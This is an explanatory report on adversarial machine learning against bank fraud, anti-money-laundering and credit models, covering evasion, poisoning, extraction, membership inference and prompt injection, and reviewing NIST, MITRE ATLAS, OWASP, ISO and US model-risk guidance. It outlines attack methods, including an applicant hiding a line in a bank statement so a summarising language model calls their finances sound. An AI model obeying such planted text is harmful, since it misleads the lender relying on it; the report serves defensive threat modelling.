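# Adversarial machine learning in finance: guidance for threat modelling and gaps in defensive research

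## Financial models and the ways they can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. This allows attacks that ordinary software does not face, because an outsider can tamper with the examples or search for inputs on which the learned pattern fails. Researchers often shorten the field's name to AML, but banks use AML to mean anti-money laundering, so the full name avoids confusion in finance.

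Banks, lenders and payment companies use machine learning models to stop fraudulent card payments, identify customers who may be laundering money and estimate whether a borrower will repay. In each case, somebody profits when the model is wrong. How that person might cause an error depends on which inputs they control, what they learn from the output, and how long the institution takes to discover the error.

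### Three systems from input to decision

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, including a researcher at the payment processor Worldline, describes five checks on card payments. The terminal verifies the PIN, the card's status and the balance. Simple if-then rules block payments that look plainly fraudulent. Expert-written scoring rules and a learned model then each rate the risk, and human investigators telephone the holders of the riskiest cards. A payment request carries little information (merchant, cardholder, amount, date, time), so the system adds details from the customer's purchase history, such as average weekly spending and the location of the last purchase.

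In that design, the model scores payments after authorisation, and a high score leads to a phone call and perhaps a blocked card. Other systems score payments before authorising them. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes one such detector at an unnamed European retail bank. The detector has 200 milliseconds to score each payment on 87 features, then blocks suspicious payments or refers them to an analyst. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before.

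Gradient-boosted trees are the usual choice for financial tables, though newer models have begun to outperform them. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test at the payment company Ant International of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. While no model in the test was intervening, the 0.5% of payments that the transformer ranked riskiest contained 29.8% of those that later proved bad, compared with 7.4% for the company's gradient-boosted trees. Once the models made real decisions, the transformer's rate of chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) was 28% lower. Findings about attacks on trees may not hold for a system like this.

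The person paying sees only whether the payment went through, not the score. The bank learns whether a payment was fraudulent in two ways. Investigators check a few payments and label them within days. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that for the rest, the bank waits for cardholders to dispute charges and treats any payment still undisputed after a set period, such as a month, as genuine. Unnoticed fraud therefore enters the training data with the wrong label, and a new fraud method can work for weeks before most of the training data reflects it.

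Money-laundering monitors work more slowly and mostly on accounts. Their inputs include what customers told the bank about their identity and habits, along with totals over a period, such as money in, money out and the number of different counterparties. *AMLgentex* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), a project with the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, states that most monitoring systems in practice still rely on rules, which are easy to read but inefficient. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) cites a figure of over 98% for the share of alarms that can be false. A learned model can serve as a second stage after the rules. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) proposes this, with the model running in periodic batches because banks have little need for speed. It mentions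 one reporting deadline of 60 days.

A bank officer reviews each alarm and either dismisses it or reports it to the national financial intelligence unit. The bank is not allowed to disclose the alarm. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) notes that banks rarely learn the outcome of their reports, and laundering has no direct victim who would complain, so the true label may never come. The model is therefore trained largely on past suspicions. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), a study of money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to move funds) at one institution, used better labels, which came from police filings and analysts' confirmations. However, the filings can come late, and any mule whom nobody caught is labelled an honest customer.

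A credit-scoring model estimates the probability that an applicant will default. Its inputs are the income, job and loan amount the applicant states, the lender's own records, and a credit bureau's history of loans and missed payments. The lender compares the probability with a cut-off and often uses it to set the interest rate. The traditional model is logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and gradient-boosted trees are a common alternative. The applicant sees the decision and the price, and in the United States also the main reasons for a refusal. Lenders commonly label a loan as bad once payments are 90 days overdue, and they may watch it for a year or more before settling the label. They get no repayment label for applicants they reject.

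The three systems may come to share components. *CADENCE* (2026) describes PRAGMA, a transformer trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million customers, which its developers adapt to both credit scoring and fraud detection. A weakness in a shared component could then affect both.

### Measuring a detector when fraud is rare

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) published a widely used dataset of European card payments from two days in September 2013. Of its 284,807 transactions, 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent, so a program that approves every payment would be right 99.83% of the time.

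A useful detector might flag 300 payments, 120 of them fraudulent, and miss another 50 frauds. Its 180 false alarms and 50 missed frauds add up to 230 mistakes, giving it an accuracy of 99.77%, which is lower than that of a program that flags nothing. If attackers then found a way to slip all 170 frauds past the detector while the false alarms continued, its accuracy would fall only to 99.65%. A bank that monitored only accuracy would hardly notice that its detector was no longer catching any fraud.

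Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 120 of 300, or 40%. Recall is the share of frauds that the detector flags, here 120 of 170, or 71%. The attack reduces both to zero. The bank that Mestre and colleagues profile handles 4.2 million payments a day, of which 0.08% are fraudulent. At that volume, a precision of 71% and a recall of 83% mean roughly 2,800 frauds caught, 570 missed and 1,100 false alarms each day.

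Both measures depend on the threshold above which the bank flags a payment. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers all thresholds. A common way to compute it is average precision, which ranks the payments by score and adds up the precision at each step down the list, weighted by the gain in recall, or $\sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})P_n$. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* has a toy case of ten payments in which the two frauds rank first and fourth. Finding the first fraud brings half the recall at a precision of 1, and finding the second brings the other half at a precision of 2/4, so the result is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about the share of positive cases, which is 0.2 in the toy case and 0.0017 in the card data. A PR-AUC of 0.3 may therefore be poor on one data set and respectable on another.

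ROC-AUC, the older measure, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen genuine payment. It can rank models differently from average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve and is an estimate of PR-AUC. In one comparison in the Fraud Detection Handbook, a deep decision tree scores higher than a shallow one on ROC-AUC (0.788 against 0.763) but lower on average precision (0.309 against 0.496). The handbook recommends average precision because investigators can check only about one payment in a thousand, and average precision gives more weight to the highest-ranked payments. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that PR-AUC is not always the better measure for rare classes. It also shows that PR-AUC can favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are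 more common, which is a real concern for a lender. The most useful figure for judging an attack is probably recall at the threshold the bank uses, measured before and after the attack.

### Five kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common vocabulary for describing attacks, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Five of its terms matter most in finance.

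Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it, without altering the model. Someone with a stolen card might keep purchases close to the owner's usual amounts and hours so that the fraud score stays under the threshold.

Poisoning means corrupting the training data or labels so that the model learns something false. For example, because undisputed card payments are labelled genuine by default, frauds small enough for cardholders to overlook would train the next version of the model to treat such payments as genuine. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, consider deliberate poisoning difficult because even many fraudsters working together could scarcely inject enough transactions to matter among the huge number a production system handles. They consider evasion the greater danger for card fraud, but concede that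 frequent retraining gives recent payments extra weight, which would make poisoning easier.

An attacker can also try to steal information from a model. Model extraction is copying a model's behaviour by querying it and training a substitute on the outputs. A dishonest loan broker might send an online lender hundreds of applications with slightly different figures and use the decisions to build a private copy of its credit model. Membership inference is using a model's behaviour to work out whether a given person's record was in its training data. If a lender trained a model only on customers in debt-relief programmes, a successful inference would reveal that a named person had been in such a programme.

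In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows that text as an instruction. For example, if a lender uses a language model to summarise the documents supporting a loan application, an applicant could hide a line in a bank statement telling the model to describe their finances as sound.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its structure, parameters and training data. Few criminals know this much, though a corrupt employee or a supplier might come close. Researchers still study white-box attacks because they test a defence against the best-informed attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be a numerical score or just the final decision. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features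 the model uses but not its parameters.

Black-box attackers can train a substitute model, design an attack using full knowledge of that substitute, and try it on the real target, since attacks often transfer from one model to another. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In finance, though, queries are hard to make and the responses can reveal little. A card fraudster needs a live card for each series of tests and learns only whether a transaction is approved or refused. Even an approval is ambiguous, because investigators may block the card the next day. A launderer whose transfer goes through cannot tell whether the bank has reported it as suspicious. Loan applicants can learn more, particularly where the lender must give reasons for a refusal.

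### Why methods from image recognition fall short

Much of what researchers know about evasion comes from work on images. An attacker can slightly change every one of a photograph's many thousands of pixels so that the model classifies it differently but a person sees no difference. With white-box access, the attacker can easily compute which direction of change moves the model's score fastest and take a small step in that direction.

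The small numerical changes used to attack image models may produce an impossible record when applied to a loan application. Amounts cannot be negative, occupations have no values in between, and a monthly instalment has to match the loan amount, rate and term. Images have no real equivalent of these constraints. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which attacks taken from continuous data such as images produced infeasible examples on network security and phishing data, which have similar constraints.

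Attackers also cannot directly change many of the fields a model uses. A loan applicant can misstate their income but cannot edit the credit bureau's file. Card fraud models rely heavily on aggregates, such as weekly averages. To produce a particular average, a fraudster must find real purchases that yield it when combined with the cardholder's existing ones. According to Lunghi and colleagues, such purchases are extremely hard to find and sometimes do not exist. Attackers cannot even observe some inputs, such as the recent number of frauds at a given shop terminal.

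Because fraud is rare, an attacker training a substitute model has few fraudulent examples to learn from. Lunghi and colleagues report that most attacks also become much less effective on imbalanced data unless the attacker adapts them. Regular retraining adds another obstacle by changing the model under attack. These obstacles do not make a financial model safe, since a gang with enough stolen cards could use each only once and finish its tests before the model changes. But they do make a success rate measured on images very weak evidence of how well an attack would work against a bank. Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) observe in a later survey that most of the work has been on images.

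### Attacks, ordinary fraud and drift

Most fraud is not an attack on a model. A thief who buys a television with a stolen card without considering the detector commits ordinary fraud, and if the payment goes through, the detector has made an error. The same purchase is evasion if the thief chooses the amount or time to lower the fraud score. Transaction data do not record intent, so any count of real attacks is uncertain. Criminals also use a similar form of evasion against rules that involve no machine learning. US banks must report currency transactions above $10,000, so launderers split large sums into smaller ones.

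Drift is a change over time in the data that a model receives. People shop differently in the holidays, so a fraud detector trained in October may do worse in December with no attacker involved. But Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also count fraudsters' changing tactics as a source of drift, so a bank cannot tell from a fall in recall alone whether shoppers or fraudsters have changed their behaviour.

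Criminals also use AI to deceive people, for example by cloning a voice to persuade a clerk to send money or by writing fluent phishing emails. Hardening a fraud model against altered inputs does not make people harder to deceive. The same tools can also be used to attack models. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Vassilev and colleagues class these as evasion because the target was a face-recognition system.

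### Threat models

A threat model is a written account of who may attack a system, what they want, know and can change, what each attack would cost them, and what harm it would do. Lunghi and colleagues build theirs from the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a card-fraud detector, one entry might describe a group that has bought stolen card numbers and wants to buy goods before the cards stop working. The group can see which payments are approved or refused, and may know about some of a cardholder's past purchases. It can choose the amount, time and shop for each payment, but cannot alter the card's past transactions. The group may lose a card when a payment is refused, and the bank or merchant faces a chargeback when a fraudulent payment succeeds.

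The entry for a money-laundering monitor would be quite different, because those attackers own the accounts, can spend months making them look normal, and get almost no feedback. A bank that underrates the threat in such an entry leaves its model exposed to the first competent attacker. Overrating the threat does harm every day, because defences usually reduce accuracy, and a less accurate fraud detector declines more honest customers' payments or misses more ordinary fraud.

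## Technical guidance written for every sector

A bank writing its first threat model can draw on vocabularies of attacks, catalogues of attackers' techniques and lists of security controls that standards bodies, security agencies and volunteer groups publish for use in any industry. These documents are not law, but a contract or a regulator can require a bank to follow one. The most detailed is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in March 2025 as AI 100-2e2025.

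### How the NIST taxonomy sorts attacks

Vassilev and colleagues first divide AI systems into predictive and generative. Predictive systems output a class or a number, such as a fraud score, and generative systems produce text, images or other content, such as a summary of an applicant's bank statements. Within each group, they sort attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

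At the training stage, the attacker may control some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. At the deployment stage, the attacker can only change the model's inputs or learn from its outputs. For generative models, the training stage includes initial training on huge collections of text and any later fine-tuning. Different companies often carry out those steps, so a bank may inherit a problem from a supplier it has never dealt with.

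The taxonomy lists three goals for attacks on predictive systems. An availability breakdown stops other people from using the system properly, an integrity violation makes the model give the answer the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model. A money launderer who gets a monitoring model to pass transfers as normal commits an integrity violation. Someone who corrupts the model's training data so that it flags nearly everything causes an availability breakdown, because analysts can no longer work through the alarms. Attacks on generative systems can have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the model's output.

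Five of the six capabilities for attacking predictive systems are control over the training data, the model, the inputs at deployment or the source code, and the ability to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction, under which the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. This fits card fraud well, because the thief makes the payment and the cardholder decides whether to dispute it. It fits less well when criminals open the account themselves, since they can get a payment labelled genuine by not disputing it. For generative systems, the list also includes control over a resource, such as a document or web page, that the model will read. Indirect prompt injection depends on this capability, because the instruction arrives in such a resource.

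Most attack types have a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, NISTAML.025 for black-box evasion and NISTAML.031 for model extraction. A bank's fraud team, its security team and an outside supplier can use these codes to check that they mean the same type of attack.

### Defences against evasion

Vassilev and colleagues identify three defences against evasion that have remained reasonably effective. The first is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and adds the attacked examples to the data with their correct labels. It takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

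Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and returns the answer that the original model $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+\eta)=c], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

If one answer leads by a wide enough margin, no change to $x$ below a certain size can alter the result. This mathematical guarantee holds only for some inputs, and it measures size as Euclidean distance, which is reasonable for pixels. On a loan application, that measure would treat income, age and an occupation code as interchangeable quantities, and the noise would create applications that nobody could submit, so the guarantee would cover the wrong set of changes for a lender.

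Formal verification uses logical methods to prove that no permitted change to an input will alter the model's answer. A lender's own rules about valid applications could in principle help define the permitted changes. However, the methods require a lot of computation, work poorly on large neural networks and support only some mathematical operations.

Other defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that defeated ten methods for detecting altered inputs and another that broke thirteen published defences using adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test. The developers of those thirteen defences had also tried adaptive attacks, but not thoroughly enough. A later result showed that detecting altered inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. A bank buying a "robust" fraud detector should therefore ask who has tried to break it knowing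 how its defence works, and how thoroughly they tried.

### Defences against poisoning

Poisoning that lowers a model's overall performance is the easiest kind to notice, because ordinary measures such as precision and recall fall. To prevent it, developers can clean the training data or change the training method. One cleaning method, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each example and discards it if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. Other cleaning methods look for outliers. Changes to training include combining the votes of several models and ignoring the examples that fit worst.

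These methods need care in fraud detection. Because frauds are so rare, an accuracy test could pass examples that hide a whole type of fraud. Genuine frauds also tend to look odd, so a filter that removes outliers could discard the examples the bank most needs.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's output for only a few chosen cases, and Vassilev and colleagues call it "notoriously challenging" to defend against. A variant targets a whole subgroup of the data. In tabular data, an attacker can do this by mislabelling records from that subgroup. The attack requires little knowledge of the model, and the number of records needed is proportional to the subgroup's size. This weakens the argument by Lunghi and colleagues that fraudsters cannot inject enough payments to matter. Their payments may be too few to affect a whole card portfolio, but affecting a narrow group, such as small payments to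 one type of merchant, would take far fewer. Defences against subgroup poisoning also have proven inherent limits. The remaining protections are mostly conventional security: restricting who can change training data, recording where it came from and checking that nobody has altered it.

Backdoor poisoning teaches a model to give a wrong answer whenever a particular pattern appears. Researchers have proposed many defences, but most are for image models and assume a fixed pattern. Some failed when tested on malware detectors. One method that works on tabular data trains a second model to recognise backdoored models, but it first requires training thousands of example models. Vassilev and colleagues regard defending against malicious code from a supplier as an open problem.

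### Protecting training records and the model

The main defence for training records is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what an outsider sees. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ by one record, and let $M$ be the training procedure. For every set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that the results look almost the same with or without the record, so membership inference cannot work well. But more privacy generally means a less accurate model, so organisations often accept a large $\varepsilon$. The 2020 US Census release used 19.61, which in theory allows one person's record to make a result about 330 million times more likely. Actual leakage may be far lower, because this bound covers the worst case and is often loose. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend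 attacking one's own model to measure the leakage.

Differential privacy does not stop anyone from copying the model. To prevent copying, a company can limit the number of queries and look for suspicious patterns in them, but a determined attacker with enough resources can get around both defences. Exact copying is impossible in general, though an approximate copy can still help an attacker. Researchers have extracted logistic regression models and decision trees from online services, and both types are common in lending.

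No available defence fully stops prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing applications on the assumption that it will sometimes succeed, for example by giving separate language models different permissions. A model that reads applicants' documents would then be unable to approve a loan.

### What the taxonomy leaves to the bank

Papers on defences use such different assumptions and tests that their results often cannot be compared. Making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy and its fairness between groups, which would matter to a lender with duties under discrimination law. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not recommend a level of acceptable risk or explain how an organisation should weigh these trade-offs, because the answers depend on how the model is used.

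Banks also have theoretical reasons to doubt that securing a model once is enough. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST presents the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

Vassilev and colleagues discuss finance only briefly. Their summary of research on tabular data cites one study of evasion in financial applications and one of poisoning in business applications. They also name finance as a field where a grey-box attacker's knowledge of the features matters, because institutions calculate features from raw data before training. Their list of common data types omits graphs, which money-laundering researchers rely on. They include graph neural networks, which score accounts using the accounts they are connected to, among several model types that have leaked general facts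 about their training data. They give banks no advice on how a launderer might rearrange transfers to mislead such a network.

The March 2025 edition is still the latest final version. NIST issued a corrected PDF in April 2025 and noted an error in the index that June. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102e2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents, AI systems that can take actions, and adds an index of attacks on them. Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, it also replaces "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI", so anyone searching for NIST's newer guidance will need both the old and new terms.

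### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of ordinary hacking. Each column represents a tactic, the attacker's aim at one step, and lists techniques for achieving it. Separate entries describe mitigations and case studies.

Most of the tactics come from ordinary hacking, but CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide from a security-training company, identifies two that are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers how an attacker reaches a model, from using a public service to holding a copy of its parameters. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a substitute model and testing attacks on it. An ordinary security team's existing threat model has no equivalent of either.

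The ATLAS catalogue grows quickly, so a bank that refers to it in its records should give the version. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies as of autumn 2025. CyberDefenders counts 16 tactics and about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release.

The autumn 2025 version also introduced a rating for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a test on a real system, and "realized" means an actual attacker has used it. Cunningham (2026), who works on the project at MITRE, reports that users can now filter the catalogue by this rating. This helps a bank with a limited budget, but a low rating is weak evidence of safety. A fraudster who evades a bank's model has no reason to publish the method, and the bank may never notice.

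### OWASP's lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer organisation best known for its list of common website flaws, publishes two relevant top-ten lists. Each entry describes a risk, gives example scenarios and suggests precautions. The lists are useful for training staff and as a first check that nothing obvious is missing, but neither is detailed enough to serve as a set of controls.

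The Machine Learning Security Top Ten dates from 2023 and is labelled a draft. It lists mostly the same attacks as NIST's taxonomy for predictive AI but uses different names, such as "input manipulation" for evasion and "model theft" for extraction. Its entry on "model skewing", which is poisoning in NIST's terms, gives the example of an attacker who feeds a lender's model false feedback about past loans so that the next version approves riskier applicants.

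The 2025 edition of the better-known Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications lists prompt injection first and also covers leaks of sensitive information and models with too much power to act. It suits a bank's chatbot or document reader but has little bearing on a fraud detector made of decision trees.

### NIST's control documents

NIST is also working on guidance about what organisations should do. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues), or the Cyber AI Profile, adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It has three parts: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and countering attackers who use AI. Protecting a fraud-detection model from attempts to mislead it falls under the first part, and defending against phone calls that use cloned voices falls under the third.

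Comments on the preliminary draft of NIST's Cyber AI Profile closed on 30 January 2026. NIST still listed the profile as a draft that August, when Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026) published *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1*. Participants at a second workshop requested a consistent AI taxonomy and asked how stable the profile would be, according to another *Workshop Summary Report* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026).

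The control overlays are more specific. Each selects the controls that matter for a type of AI system from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, and explains how to adapt them. The overlay for predictive AI exists only as an outline, which NIST (2026) issued for discussion in January. The outline works through eleven controls as examples, with the relevant attack codes from the taxonomy, and lists nearly fifty more that the overlay might include. One of the eleven is threat modelling, which is not in the standard set of controls that NIST assumes an organisation already has.

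The outline's two example uses are predicting when machinery needs repair and screening job applicants. NIST's earlier concept paper, published in 2025, had four predictive examples. Abaya, writing for the technology company Pellera, lists credit underwriting among the paper's uses, but the outline omits it.

NIST planned to issue a full draft by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the January outline for predictive systems. Organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

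### Agency guidance and formal standards

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published AI Data Security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. This voluntary guidance recommends ways for organisations to protect the data they use to train and run AI systems. It covers risks from data suppliers, deliberate tampering and drift. The advice includes recording where data came from, using digital signatures to show who changed it, encrypting it and controlling access. A bank could apply most of this to the files behind a fraud model. The advice is less useful against false information that arrives through normal business, because a stolen-card payment wrongly labelled genuine still has an accurate record of where it came from.

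The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and then as a European Standard, EN 304 223, around the turn of 2026. The requirements fall under 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal, and include assessing threats, testing the system and monitoring its behaviour. An auditor could check a system against them, but they are voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to them.

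The international bodies ISO and IEC have several relevant standards. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI. A company can obtain certification to this standard, but certification covers its management processes and does not show that any model can resist attack. ISO/IEC 27090, a draft in 2025, gives guidance on threats specific to AI systems, including evasion and poisoning. The ISO/IEC 24029 series is the closest of these documents to a test method. Its 2023 part explains how to assess robustness with formal methods, but it covers only neural networks, and many banks use tree-based models.

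### Placing one attack in each document

Suppose a group buys stolen card numbers. It tries purchases, notes which ones the bank approves, and changes the amounts and shops until more go through. The group knows nothing else about the bank's model. The table shows where this attack fits.

| Document | Kind | Closest place for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2e2025 | Vocabulary, with a review of defences | Black-box evasion, NISTAML.025; also extraction if the group trains a copy |
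| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue of techniques | Access through an AI-enabled product or service, then evading the model |
| OWASP machine learning list | List of risks | Input manipulation |
| OWASP language model list | List of risks | None |
| AI Data Security | Data-protection practices | None directly; the attack may later appear as drift |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Framework of security aims, in draft | Securing AI systems |
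| NIST predictive AI overlay | List of controls, in outline | Threat modelling and real-time monitoring |
| EN 304 223 | List of requirements | Assessing threats and monitoring behaviour |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on threats | Evasion |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Test method | None if the model is made of trees |

NIST's taxonomy fits most closely. The group acts at the deployment stage, seeks an integrity violation, controls its own inputs and has query access that returns only a decision. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "decision-based attacks" for attacks that rely only on the final decision. ATLAS adds the order of events, which helps a bank see where it might interrupt them. MITRE has a separate Fight Fraud Framework for the parts that don't involve a machine learning model, such as buying the cards and reselling the goods. Cunningham describes it as a model of fraudsters' tactics and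 techniques.

The match with the overlay is looser than the table suggests. None of the overlay's eleven worked controls has the code for black-box evasion, so a bank that filtered by that code today would find nothing. Real-time monitoring has only the code for extraction, although the accompanying text also mentions evasion. This may change, since the outline is incomplete.

The larger gaps concern facts that decide whether the attack is worth attempting, such as its cost. Researchers report the number of queries, which is under 1,000 for recent black-box methods, but even 1,000 queries would use up 100 stolen cards if each card lasted ten attempts. The attack is profitable only if the approved purchases earn more than those cards cost, and none of the documents in the table provides a way to calculate this. The same omission makes defences harder to assess. A limit on queries from each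 customer would not stop a group that uses each card only a few times, but it might make the attack more expensive by forcing the group to buy more cards.

Vassilev and colleagues cover feasibility constraints somewhat better. They describe FENCE, a method for generating attacks that respect relationships between features in network data. They also cite malware research that distinguishes changing a model's numerical inputs from changing the program that produces them. This distinction applies well to payments, where a thief can choose a purchase but cannot directly choose the cardholder's weekly average. However, the taxonomy has no field for recording which features an attacker can change or which combinations are valid. Its category "control of inputs at deployment" covers both an attacker who can alter every pixel of a photograph and one who can choose only an amount, a time and a shop.

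The last gap is the delay in getting labels. Several of these documents recommend monitoring a model's performance, but measuring recall requires labels that reach card issuers late and may never reach anti-money-laundering teams. Until labels arrive, a bank has to rely on signals that don't need them, such as a run of declines followed by slightly smaller purchases at the same shop.

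## Guidance for financial institutions in the United States

Banks already test, approve and monitor the models they rely on, a process called model risk management. A threat model fits easily into this process because the bank already keeps a list of its models and has people who review them independently of the developers. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on model risk management on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. It replaces SR 11-7, which dated from 2011.

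### Model risk guidance that leaves out attackers

SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention attackers, manipulation, fraud or security. It defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models" and lists sources such as a model's assumptions, its complexity and the quality of its inputs. The guidance warns that even a sound model can be risky if it is "misapplied or misused", but that passage concerns a bank using its own model badly. A detector that criminals have learned to evade still fits the definition, so a bank can treat evasion as model risk, although the guidance does not prompt it to do so.

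SR 11-7 did not discuss attackers either, but two of its passages were useful to reviewers concerned about attacks. The agencies told banks to check how small changes in a model's inputs affected its output, which resembles a crude evasion test, and to make sure that only approved people could alter its code, which guards against tampering. SR 26-2 omits both passages. A bank that rewrites its policies to match the new text should keep both safeguards.

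The guidance does not bind anyone directly. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk poorly. So an examiner could not fault a bank merely for skipping a recommended test, but could act if weak management of a fraud model had put the bank itself in danger.

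Some binding federal rules are relevant to adversarial machine learning, but they protect customer information rather than models. The agencies' information security standards require banks to identify foreseeable threats that could lead to the disclosure, misuse, alteration or destruction of customer information. These threats could include membership inference, which discloses something about a customer, and tampering with the customer records used for training. Evasion fits the standards poorly, because a fraudster who chooses a payment amount that the model will pass has not broken into a system or altered any record.

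#### Which banks and systems it covers

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. Fraudsters have no reason to target only banks above this threshold. A small bank may buy the same fraud detector as a large one but have fewer people to notice when it stops working.

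The guidance's definition of a model excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. This matters for money laundering because most monitoring systems still rely on rules, as Östman and colleagues noted. A launderer who keeps each transfer just below a fixed limit exploits a rule that the guidance doesn't cover. If a learned model then ranks the alarms that the rules produce, the guidance covers that model, but transfers that don't trigger an alarm never reach it.

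How closely a bank should examine a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose and its exposure. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's decisions, and the agencies suggest portfolio size as one measure of it. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier, so a model that monitors for money laundering should rank high. But a fraud model for a small new payment product might rank low, even if the product pays out instantly and lets fraudsters test the model cheaply. To avoid this, a bank could also rank models by how much an attacker could gain from misleading them and how easily the attacker could practise doing so.

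#### What the recommended tests would miss

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies mention out-of-sample and out-of-time testing, which checks a model on records it did not see in training, including records from a different period. These tests measure how well the model handles fraud that has already happened, but they cannot show how it handles an attacker who searches for a payment it will pass. To measure that, testers would need to change only the features an attacker controls, keep each record valid, and compare recall at the bank's usual threshold before and after the changes.

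Another recommended check, outcomes analysis, compares a model's output with what happened. This comparison is delayed for card payments because labels arrive late, and it may never be possible for money laundering. The agencies accept that the approach will depend on the data available, but they don't suggest what to use when there is no outcome data.

Ongoing monitoring has a similar gap. It is meant to check that a model still performs as expected despite changes in "products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance, or market conditions". A new method of fraud might count as a change in data relevance, but the list seems to describe ordinary drift. A team that follows it could see recall fall and retrain the model on recent data without asking whether somebody had caused the fall. If the recent data were poisoned, retraining would make matters worse.

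Other parts of the guidance are more useful against attackers than their wording suggests. Under the guidance, banks should assess risk across all their models, including risk from shared data or methods. If a fraud model and a credit model use the same customer data, poisoning that data could damage both. Banks should also subject models to "effective challenge", a critical review by independent experts with enough influence to get things changed. Those experts could include someone with experience of attacking models.

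The agencies also say that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, as long as it pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. This helps a fraud team that has to respond to a new attack within days, but it also carries some risk, because an attacker may have planted some of the newest data and a rushed update leaves little time to look for it.

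Many banks buy models, and suppliers often keep the code, data and methods secret. The agencies still expect a bank to understand how a bought model works and what data the supplier used, and to monitor the model's results. The agencies don't mention tests against attacks, so the bank has to request them in the contract.

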